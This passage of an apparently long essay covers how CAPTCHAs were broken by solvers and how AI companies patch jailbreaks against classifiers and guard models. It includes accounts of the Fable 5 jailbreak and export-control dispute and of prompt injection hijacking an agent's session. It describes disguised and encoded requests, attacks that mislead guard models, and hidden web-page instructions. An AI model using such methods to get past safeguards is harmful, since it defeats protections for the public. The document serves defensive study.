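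Rollback takes no effort until the vendor needs it, but it works only if the vendor can reach the machine. CrowdStrike's sensor starts early when Windows boots, so a machine could crash again before it downloaded the corrected file. Keeping more of the detection on the vendor's servers, as CloudAV proposed, would let the vendor correct a bad rule in one place. But that correction wouldn't restore a machine that had already quarantined a file it needs to start, and a machine without a network connection would have to rely on its stored protection.

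## CAPTCHAs: public tests that had to be replaced

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, went out of date because software got better at solving them, whereas spam rules and antivirus signatures go out of date mainly because attackers change what they send. CAPTCHAs are also the clearest attempt to build a filter that follows Kerckhoffs's principle, with everything public except a small secret.

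### A filter with something like a key

In November 1999, the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, used this poll to show why websites need a test that most people can pass and current programs can't.

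A typical CAPTCHA picks an image at random, distorts it at random and asks the visitor what it shows. Von Ahn and colleagues required the program's code to be public, so an attacker may know everything except the random choices the program makes for each visitor. They ruled out tests that depend on a secret database, such as questions about paragraphs from a secret book, because anyone who obtained the book could pass without any advance in artificial intelligence (AI).

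The random choices are much like a key, since they are small and secret and the website replaces them for every visitor at no cost. As with a cipher, though, a new key helps only if the method is strong. The strength of a CAPTCHA comes from an AI problem that nobody has solved, and von Ahn and colleagues proved for two designs that a program good enough at the test could be used to solve the problem. One design shows pairs of images and asks whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. If a program passes with probability *η* and there are *n* images, someone could use it to identify a distorted image by comparing that image with all *n* originals and picking at random from those the program calls a match. This succeeds with probability of at least

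*η / (1 + 2n(1 − η))*

With 1,000 images, the proof guarantees that a program that passes 99.9% of the time would identify at least a third of distorted images. For a program that passes 90% of the time, the guarantee falls to about 0.4%. The proof therefore establishes little about programs that are good but not nearly perfect, and such programs may be good enough for an attacker.

For CAPTCHAs, an AI problem counts as "hard" if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that it is hard. If cryptographers worry that attackers can factor 1,024-bit numbers, they can switch to 2,048-bit ones, but the difficulty of an AI problem can't be raised this way. Von Ahn and colleagues suggested two remedies: make visitors pass several tests, or switch to a different problem. They pointed out that switching is easier for a CAPTCHA than for a cipher, because an encrypted message may have to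 stay secret for years, while a CAPTCHA only has to resist programs that exist when the visitor answers it. They therefore expected from the start that websites would have to replace their tests.

### Solving rates since 2003

Yahoo's test, which showed one distorted word, was already failing when von Ahn and colleagues published their theory. They reported that a program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik could pass it about 80% of the time. In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, Mori and Malik (2003) reported a success rate of 92%, and 33% on a harder version that required three words.

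Websites responded with harder text. Elie Bursztein and colleagues studied the weaknesses of text CAPTCHAs in 2011, and in 2014 they described a general method for solving many of them. Around the same time, Google researchers found that a neural network could read even the hardest text in reCAPTCHA, the company's CAPTCHA service, almost perfectly.

Google then introduced reCAPTCHA v2, whose puzzles ask visitors to select the pictures, or the parts of one picture, that show something like a bus. Researchers have reported these results against it:

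| Year | Solver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Image-recognition software | 70.8% |
| 2021 | Object detector | 83.3% |
| 2024 | Detector trained partly on reCAPTCHA images | 100% |
| 2025 | Commercial general-purpose model | 68.0% |
| 2026 | Free models on an ordinary laptop | 92.6% |

The 2021 result came after Google had made several major security updates, but *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) still called the service "essentially broken". The 100% figure is from Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, who also found no significant difference in how many puzzles people and their bot had to solve. The lower 2025 figure is for a solver that had no special training and could attempt 26 kinds of CAPTCHA, so it doesn't mean that the test had become more secure.

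The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because those for 2024 and 2026 count whole sessions, in which a solver may face several puzzles. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb's (2026) free models got only 58% of one kind of puzzle and 43.5% of the other exactly right. The models still passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions, partly because reCAPTCHA accepts some imperfect answers and offers another puzzle after a failure.

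Von Ahn and colleagues recommended making users solve more than one puzzle in a row. If a program solves 10% of puzzles, requiring two in a row cuts its success rate to 1%. But offering it a new puzzle after each failure, up to 20 in total, raises the rate to 88%. Websites can't easily refuse second attempts, since people make mistakes too.

### New pictures and new tasks

reCAPTCHA gives every visitor new pictures, and in some puzzles it replaces each picture as soon as the visitor selects it. This stops a program from memorising answers but not from recognising buses. The task itself varies little. In 1,000 puzzles that Sivakorn and Gottlieb collected, there were only 13 kinds of object to find, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the puzzles. Once software can recognise those objects, a new picture is like a new key for a cipher that the enemy can already break.

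An operator can also alter the pictures to confuse a particular solver. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, tested this against a solver that combined a fast detector with a slower general-purpose model. Small alterations cut the detector's accuracy from 83% to zero, but the slower model still got 75% right. Retraining the detector on the slower model's answers brought it back to 65%. In a simulated year of monthly alterations, the solver recovered every time. The slower model's labels were only about 70% accurate, but retraining on them worked as well as retraining on perfect labels.

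This was a simulation, and a real operator might also notice the failed attempts and block the solver. But it shows that attackers can continually update their classifiers too. Here the operator's monthly changes supplied the examples the solver needed to adapt to them.

Changing a CAPTCHA's task can help more than changing its pictures, because a solver may lack the skill the new task requires. But a new task doesn't always help. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA v2's users, says that researchers had shown the image task was insecure four years before Google adopted it in 2014.

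Liu, Luo and colleagues designed 27 new tasks for *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) after finding that leading models could pass older logic puzzles 80% to 100% of the time. The new tasks include assembling a moving jigsaw and recognising a shape that is visible only through motion. People passed 98.8% of the tests, taking 31 seconds on average, while the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 5.9%.

Liu and colleagues selected for this large gap by keeping a task only if people passed more than 90% of a trial set and a then-current model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed less than 30%. The results show that such tasks existed in February 2026, but not how long they would remain hard, and stronger models have appeared since.

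Other results from 2026 suggest that the advantage may be brief. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Four models read all the distorted text correctly. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% across all ten kinds. It averaged 62% on harder versions of five of them, so making the tasks harder still had some effect.

In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between people and models. On 20 kinds of puzzle, people scored 94.1% and three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. Training closed much of the gap for a small open-weight model, whose score rose from 11.4% to 71.7% after it practised on puzzles of the same kinds. Before training, it had submitted an answer in only about a fifth of its attempts, so its low score reflected a failure to finish the procedure more than an inability to understand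 the pictures. A defence that relies on such a failure is unlikely to last.

Training like this is possible because a program can create the puzzles and check the answers, as a practical CAPTCHA requires. Zhang and colleagues made 50,000 puzzles and used the answer checker to reward the model when it succeeded. If a website publishes its puzzle generator, as von Ahn and colleagues wanted, attackers can generate as many practice puzzles as they like.

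Some capable models still struggle with CAPTCHAs because they run out of time. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account of a powerful Claude model that had to find the odd shape out and kept reconsidering its choice until the test expired. Sivakorn and Gottlieb had an AI assistant attempt live reCAPTCHA puzzles, and every failure they observed was a timeout. The assistant took 38 seconds on average for one kind of puzzle and 84 for the other, and a session expires after about two minutes. A time limit may stop slow models for now, but the free models on the laptop answered in about a second.

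### Hidden scores

Google's newer systems rely less on puzzles. With reCAPTCHA v2, visitors tick a box, and those whom Google rates as low risk, based on their browser, cookies and browsing history, get through without a puzzle. reCAPTCHA v3 has no puzzles. It gives the website a score for each visitor, from 0.0 for highly suspicious to 1.0 for very likely human, and the website's operator chooses the threshold.

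This abandons the public design. The visitor can't see the score, and the system depends on private data about people's past behaviour. Von Ahn and colleagues would not have accepted it as a CAPTCHA, because they didn't allow security to depend on a secret database or secret code.

Behavioural evidence makes attacks harder. When Plesner and colleagues ran their bot repeatedly from one internet address, it had little trouble for 20 runs. On the next run, reCAPTCHA kept giving it puzzles until the researchers stopped after about 200 puzzles. In the tests by Song and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 got 88% of answers right on eight kinds of puzzle, but only 24% when its clicks and drags also had to follow a plausible sequence. Another model got the best score under this rule, 45%. These models hadn't been trained to satisfy the rule, however, and training might help them as it helped the small model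 in *CaptchaArena*.

A website also has to decide what to do with visitors who get low scores. Some are people with a new device or little browsing history, and blocking them could shut them out of a service they need, so many websites show low-scoring visitors an image puzzle instead. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call this fallback the weakest link, and their test supports that view. They used browsers with no history and no Google account, so reCAPTCHA consistently gave them puzzles, and their software solved enough to get through in most sessions.

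*Dazed & Confused* argues that reCAPTCHA v2's true purpose is to collect tracking cookies and free image labels for profit. The system's security flaws don't prove that motive. But Plesner and colleagues found evidence that it relies heavily on cookies and browsing history, so people who protect their privacy may face more puzzles.

### What people pay, and what attackers pay people

CAPTCHAs also take up users' time. If a million people each spend 31 seconds on a test, as in the trial of the 27 new tasks, they lose about 8,600 hours. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles et al., 2023) measured people's speed and accuracy on tests that popular websites were using and compared them with published results for bots. The bots were generally faster and more accurate. The tests were therefore taking up people's time while doing little to distinguish them from bots.

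Some people can't take a visual test, so websites can offer an audio version. Attackers can use it too, which makes the website only as secure as the easier of the two tests. Plesner and colleagues cite early software that solved up to 71% of audio tests.

Attackers can also pay people to solve the tests. In 2010, Motoyama and colleagues studied the services that sell this labour. If a service charges $1 per 1,000 solutions and a spammer earns 5 cents from each fake account, the CAPTCHA costs the spammer a tenth of a cent per account, which is too little to deter them. At that price, paying people would have been cheaper than using the commercial model in the 2025 study, which cost 2.4 cents per puzzle.

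Changing the task doesn't stop paid solvers, because an attacker can hire people to do any task that ordinary visitors can do. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise of these tests as economic, in that the task should take a person little effort but be expensive to automate. Paid solving limits that expense, since attackers don't need to spend more on software than they would on hiring people.

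A CAPTCHA can still deter attackers who earn less from each attempt than a solution costs. But as software improves, a website needs more tests to separate programs from people. Suppose people pass a test 90% of the time and programs 10%. If the website sets three tests and requires two passes, about 97% of people and 3% of programs get through. If programs improve to 80%, separating the two groups equally well takes more than 150 tests, which no visitor would tolerate. If programs reach 90%, they pass as often as people do, and no number of tests can separate the two groups.

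Switching a CAPTCHA to another task restores the gap between people and software only if there is still something that people do much better. Retraining a spam filter can work for decades because spammers still have to sell something, which gives the filter something to detect, but a CAPTCHA relies on a difference in ability that frequent updates can't preserve while software is catching up.

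## Patching jailbreaks in language models

Companies patch jailbreaks much as antivirus vendors release signatures. Someone finds an attack, and the company changes its filter to stop it. But attackers can keep the idea and change all the words, so a patch that blocks only the original prompt achieves very little. A useful patch also has to block versions that nobody has sent yet.

### The patching cycle

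A patch usually takes six steps:

1. A user, a paid tester or a monitoring program finds a prompt that seems to get past the safeguards.
2. Staff or a second model confirm that the prompt works and that the answer is harmful.
3. A language model writes variants that use the same trick to make other requests.
4. Engineers retrain the filter on the variants and on harmless prompts, or add new rules.
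5. They measure how many harmless prompts the new filter blocks and adjust it if there are too many.
6. The company releases the new filter and goes on looking for jailbreaks.

The variants help the filter learn to recognise a disguise rather than the topic of the request. Suppose a disguise gets a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock. A filter trained on that one prompt might learn only to block questions about locks. Adding variants that use the same disguise to ask about fifty other things makes this less likely, because the disguise is all they have in common. The training data also needs harmless prompts that look a little like the disguise, or the filter may start blocking those too.

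### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, seem to have run the first systematic test of this cycle. They protected three language models with Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's guard model, and attacked them with six kinds of jailbreak. Some disguised a request, some had another model rewrite it until it worked, and one led up to it gradually over a conversation. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each kind. A language model then made 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each kind, and five methods used the results:

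| Method | How it responds to a new attack |
|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model writes patterns that match the attack and its variants |
| Fine-tuned guard | The guard model trains further on attacks, variants and harmless prompts |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts, using a list of numbers that represents each prompt's content |
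| Examples for the guard | The guard sees the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt |
| Defensive text | A language model writes a reminder of the chatbot's principles, which the system adds to similar prompts |

The regular expressions are the closest thing in the study to hand-written rules, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, with up to five tries at each pattern. The software rejected any pattern that failed to match the attack it was written for or that matched a known harmless prompt. The finished filter blocked any prompt that matched a pattern.

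After one example of each kind of attack, the regular expressions cut the success rate of further attacks of those kinds more than 15-fold, and the fine-tuned guard cut it more than 240-fold. Peng and colleagues then tested altered versions, such as attacks with a disguise the defender hadn't seen. The fine-tuned guard still cut the success rate of these attacks more than 15-fold, but the regular expressions lost much more of their effectiveness. If 300 of every 1,000 attacks had succeeded before the update, the fine-tuned guard would let through about 1 in 1,000 attacks of a known kind and 19 in 1,000 altered ones.

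This is a fairly direct comparison of written and learned filters, because both received the same attacks and both changed in response. Updating helped both a great deal. The learned filter was better mainly at catching altered attacks, presumably because a regular expression matches particular strings and an altered attack may contain none of them.

Variants accounted for much of the improvement. Without them, attacks of both sorts succeeded against the fine-tuned guard 12% of the time on average. With all 1,000 attempts per kind, that rate fell to about 1.3%, while the success rate against the regular expressions only halved. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped the fine-tuned guard somewhat, but the number of variants mattered more.

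Some of the variants were faulty. One was supposed to ask how to make a bomb but instead asked how to make a device that could warn a community of an emergency. A filter trained on such a prompt as an example of an attack may learn to block harmless requests.

Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned guard's threshold so that it refused as many harmless training prompts as before fine-tuning, and refusals of other harmless prompts rose only slightly. But they took the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. They acknowledge that the guard may have adapted to that collection, so a company whose customers ask different questions might see more false positives.

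The experiment also skipped the first two steps of the cycle. The researchers assumed the company could recognise a harmful answer after sending it, so every successful jailbreak was available to learn from. They also chose the altered attacks themselves, so the test didn't show how well the updated filter would resist people searching for its remaining gaps. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew the method might design attacks against it, and Huang and colleagues later did so by poisoning the retraining data.

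### Finding attacks that look unfamiliar

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues tried to automate the search for new jailbreaks. Their guard is a language model with 137 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the Llama Guard model they compared it with. It learns to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones and also checks whether each new prompt resembles anything in its training data.

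The guard represents each prompt as a list of numbers and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the training prompts vary. Suppose each prompt is represented by a single number, safe prompts average 10, unsafe ones average 20, and both have a standard deviation of 2. A new prompt at 28 is nine standard deviations from the safe average and four from the unsafe one. If the threshold is three standard deviations, the prompt is too far from both averages, so the guard treats it as a possible new attack and updates itself.

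In tests, the guard detected 95.5% of jailbreaks of unfamiliar kinds, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were such jailbreaks. It needed a median of two rounds of updating to reach its best performance against a new kind of attack, compared with four for a Llama Guard model updated in the same way. The number of rounds ranged from two to 38, so some attacks were much harder to learn than others. The updates did little damage to its performance on familiar prompts, and its median F1 score on them was 85% after the last update.

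A harmless prompt may also be far from both averages, for example if a customer writes in a rare language or pastes in an odd file. If the guard learned from such prompts as though they were attacks, it could serve those customers worse, and an attacker could cause this deliberately. This would be harder at Sangfor, where a person confirms each threat before retraining, but somebody has to be available to check.

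### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) start from a written list of the kinds of content to allow and block, called a constitution, instead of an observed attack. The constitution might allow questions about household chemicals, for example, and forbid instructions for making chemical weapons. Language models use it to write many prompts and answers of both kinds, including disguised ones, and the classifiers train on these. One classifier checks what users ask, and another checks the answer while the model writes it, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

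If Anthropic wants to block something new, its staff can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. This takes longer than editing a policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the policy each time it judges content, but the classifier, which runs on every conversation, can be small and fast. As with a word list based on company policy, outsiders have little chance to poison the training data unless staff revise the list in response to attacks.

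A list of forbidden content doesn't describe every way attackers might disguise a request for it. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found attacks that hid requests in codes, as well as universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic improved the filters for particular attacks and also changed the system's architecture. The architectural change suggests that retraining the same classifier on more examples wouldn't have been enough.

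The 2026 successor changed the architecture again. It evaluates each answer together with the request, since an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. A lightweight check screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. This is meant to reduce both compute use and unnecessary refusals, the main drawbacks of the early versions. It has the same weakness as OpenAI's two-stage system, since attacks that the first check misses never reach the second classifier.

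AISI's tests suggest that safeguards like these have made models harder to jailbreak. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. But according to the UK government, the experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Needing several hours of an expert's time is an obstacle for a casual user but not for a determined group, and automation could reduce the time needed.

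### Claude Fable 5 and the export controls

The best-documented patch to a widely used model followed a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable was for the general public, so its safeguards had to keep people from using the most dangerous of these abilities.

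Testers inside and outside Anthropic had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, but AISI, one of the testers, had made progress towards one. Its red team lead, Xander Davies, wrote on launch day that the team had developed a jailbreak in a few hours that got malicious answers to single questions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that after two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

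On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House he was concerned about a way around the safeguards, according to officials cited in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with its discussions said it was answering a request for feedback. Officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. On the afternoon of 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

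Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read their paper at Anthropic's request and describes the work in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to look for security problems directly, but it helped repair the code, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

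### Whether the bypass was serious

Anthropic said that the bypass was minor because it gave an attacker nothing new. It found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. The company also argued that withdrawing models over such narrow findings would stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

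Moussouris went further and denied that it was a jailbreak, in a post quoted by Ma (2026) in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*. In her view, the prompts worked because they were requests of the kind defenders make every day. A group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, made a similar case in an open letter. According to SC Media, they called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

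The government's view is harder to assess, because it gave little technical explanation. It hadn't published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* discussed it, and Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern. Cybersecurity News (2026) attributes the concern to reviewers at the National Security Agency as well as to Amazon's executives. An administration official told Axios that they didn't regard other models as national security threats (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). If so, the official must have disagreed with Anthropic about how much Fable added to what other models could do, or had another reason to treat it differently.

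Part of the complaint was about how Anthropic had responded. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) said that the company's handling of vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Whatever the merits of this case, the concern is more reasonable than it may seem, because a company that asks the public to rely on rapid patching depends on others believing that it will patch.

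Anthropic's comparison with other models is the strongest evidence available on the technical question, although the company had an obvious interest in the result. Moussouris, who serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee, was more independent, but most of the experts who signed the letter hadn't read the paper. Their argument also covers only Amazon's finding. Davies described a different jailbreak, which did produce malicious answers. Anthropic said on 12 June that every jailbreak disclosed to it had been harmless or minor. It may have meant only that none had unlocked abilities specific to Mythos, a narrower claim than saying no malicious request had succeeded.

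### What the patch achieved

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users around the world on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic, quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

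The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. However, the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive.

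The 99% figure is for the specific technique that Amazon reported. It corresponds to Peng and colleagues' first test, in which the fine-tuned guard stopped 99.6% of the known attacks that had previously succeeded. In their second test, with altered attacks, the guard stopped 93.6%. Anthropic gave no figures for altered versions of Amazon's technique or for the increase in false positives, so it is hard to tell whether the added protection was worth the extra false positives.

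Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If fixing it means blocking the technique, she was wrong, but defenders did end up with a worse model. When a jailbreak relies on a strange disguise, a filter can learn to recognise the disguise without blocking ordinary prompts. Amazon's technique looked like ordinary work on code, so a filter that reliably blocks it is bound to also block some ordinary work.

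Anthropic reduced the harm from false positives by sending blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and telling the user. Somebody with a harmless debugging question then gets an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal. Because false positives are less disruptive, the company can use a stricter filter than it otherwise could. However, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the patch makes most sense as a way to keep people from reaching Fable's special abilities rather than to prevent them from finding those particular flaws.

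### Safety margins

Anthropic designed Fable's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and those above 70 are clearly dangerous. A threshold of 70 blocks them all, but a disguise that lowers a dangerous request's score from 75 to 60 gets it through. A threshold of 50 would still block it. The same disguise might get a borderline request through by lowering its score from 55 to 40, but the attacker would gain much less. However, the lower threshold also blocks every request that scores between 50 and 70, and most of these are harmless.

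A margin can therefore stop some jailbreaks that nobody has seen, whereas developers can patch a jailbreak only after someone finds it. But a better disguise that took 30 points off the dangerous request's score would still get through, because the score would fall to 45, below even the lower threshold. The margin also blocks some harmless requests, whether or not anyone is attacking.

In a later description of the classifiers, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

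| Category | Example | What Fable's classifiers aim to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits or testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
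| Benign | Debugging, or installing security updates | Allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

Anthropic treats Amazon's finding as a bypass within the safety margin, where the classifier blocks requests that the company doesn't consider dangerous. This makes the word "jailbreak" ambiguous, because a critic can correctly report that the filter failed even if it only let through something it didn't need to block.

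### A scale for severity

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to make such disputes easier to settle. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

| Question | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to an attacker's abilities? | Existing tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| How many kinds of task does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
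| How easy is it to turn into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works almost immediately |
| How easily can attackers obtain it? | Specialists needed months to find it, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The total places the jailbreak on a scale from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the answer to the first question is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Assessors may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exploits something that would take a long time to patch, or if an attacker could combine it with another jailbreak.

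The answer to the first question depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 now because every vulnerability scanner can detect Log4Shell. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's technique would presumably also score CJS-0.

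This seems a sensible way to decide which patches are urgent, but it has two drawbacks. Someone has to test other models before assigning a score, which takes time, and people can disagree about which models count as widely available. And if each company judges its own model by what its competitors already allow, they could all become less strict without any single jailbreak looking serious.

Anthropic has promised to begin deploying temporary protections for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock and has opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks, which makes the first step of the patching cycle easier but reduces customers' privacy. The company has since announced improvements to the model's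 biology safeguards, and says that the categories for cybersecurity may change as it gains experience.

### How OpenAI hardens its agents

For Atlas, its browser agent, OpenAI relies more on finding attacks itself. It trains a model to attack the agent with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails, rewarding the model when an attack succeeds. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent to resist the attacks that worked, and uses them to improve the protections around the agent. The attacking model can keep searching between releases, so OpenAI doesn't have to wait for examples from criminals. Outsiders also have little opportunity to poison the training data, because OpenAI's own model produces it. But this model may overlook tricks that people would think of, so OpenAI still needs outside testers.

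In one such test, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can operate a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking the model, and it succeeded about half the time. OpenAI released fixes within one business day, according to Burges Salmon.

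The ordinary software flaws may help explain the speed of the patching. Engineers can often find the faulty line of code, correct it, and test that the attack no longer works, and rewording the attack won't bring the flaw back. They have no such line to correct when a language model obeys a malicious web page. An attack that needs both a software flaw and the model's weakness is therefore easier to stop than one that needs only the model's weakness, because fixing either one stops it.

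### Whole classes of attack or single prompts

Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a good patch blocks more than the prompt it was written for but less than a whole class of attack. Their fine-tuned guard blocked most altered versions of known attacks, even though it had no examples of those alterations. But an attacker who can try many alterations needs only one to succeed, and relative to their success rates before fine-tuning, altered attacks still got through about 15 times as often as attacks of the known kinds.

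Patches for particular models are harder to judge, because companies usually announce that they have fixed a problem without testing how far the fix extends. Anthropic is unusual in having published a figure, 99%. To show that a patch blocks a whole class of jailbreaks, a company would have to give the new filter to capable attackers who know about the old jailbreak, then compare how long they take to find a similar one with how long they take to find an entirely different one.

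AISI reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Testers are still finding routes, which they might not be if each patch had closed a large class of them. But the time needed to find a jailbreak has risen from minutes to hours, which means that the easiest routes have closed. Patches alone can't explain this increase, because the companies also trained better models and added new layers of protection over the same period.

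Anthropic also says that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually. It aims to detect them quickly and make them hard to find. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on static defences make this aim look realistic.

### Guard models that nobody can recall

When the government restricted Fable, Anthropic could switch it off within hours, and when the new classifier was ready, every user got it. Neither is possible for an open-weight guard model such as Llama Guard, because Meta can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

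Guard models need patches as much as any other filter. Yang and colleagues tested a Llama Guard model with 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful prompts and on three disguised versions of each. It detected 72% of the plain prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the prompts in the three disguises. A weak chatbot may not understand some of the disguised prompts, but a more capable one is likely to, so an old guard may offer less protection each time its operator upgrades the chatbot.

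A guard that is a language model can also be misled in the same way as a chatbot. One of the six attacks that Peng and colleagues used failed completely until they altered it to influence the guard as well as the chatbot. It then got past Llama Guard 2. Anyone with a copy of the guard can develop such attacks in private.

Operators can patch their own copies of Llama Guard without waiting for Meta. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on some 10,000 to 12,000 prompts, about half of them harmless, and trained only a small set of added parameters. An operator with some technical skill and a record of recent attacks could do the same. The patched copy would differ from the public one, so attackers could no longer be sure that a prompt that passed on their own machine would also pass on the operator's server. The two copies would still share most of their parameters and would probably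 miss many of the same attacks.

Many operators won't patch their guard models themselves. A small company may have chosen a free model because it has nobody to maintain one, and it may never learn that a jailbreak is circulating. Even if Meta released a patched version, the company would have to notice it, test it on its own customers' prompts and install it. Until then, attackers could compare the old and new versions to learn what the patch fixed, and exploit that flaw against everyone who hadn't updated.

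## How fast updates must come, and when change helps

How quickly an operator has to patch a filter depends on how long attackers need to find a new bypass (any method that gets harmful items through) and how long each bypass then stays open. If attackers need *G* days on average and each bypass stays open for *R* days, the filter is open for this share of the time:

*R / (G + R)*

| Case | Days to find a bypass | Days each stays open | Share of time open |
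|---|---|---|---|
| Slow patches | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| One-day patches | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| Slow patches, stronger filter | 300 | 10 | 3% |
| Frozen filter | 30 | No limit | 92% of the first year |

Once attackers find a bypass for a filter that is never updated, the bypass keeps working. If finding one takes 30 days on average, they can get past the filter for about 335 days of its first year and at any time after that.

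At least on this measure, patching ten times faster has the same effect as making bypasses take ten times longer to find, because only the ratio between the time to patch a bypass and the time to find one matters. An operator who can't improve the filter can therefore respond faster instead.

### Varying the assumptions

The formula assumes that attackers look for a new bypass only after the operator has closed the previous one. If they search continuously and find bypasses at random, several can be open at once, and the 25% rises to 28%.

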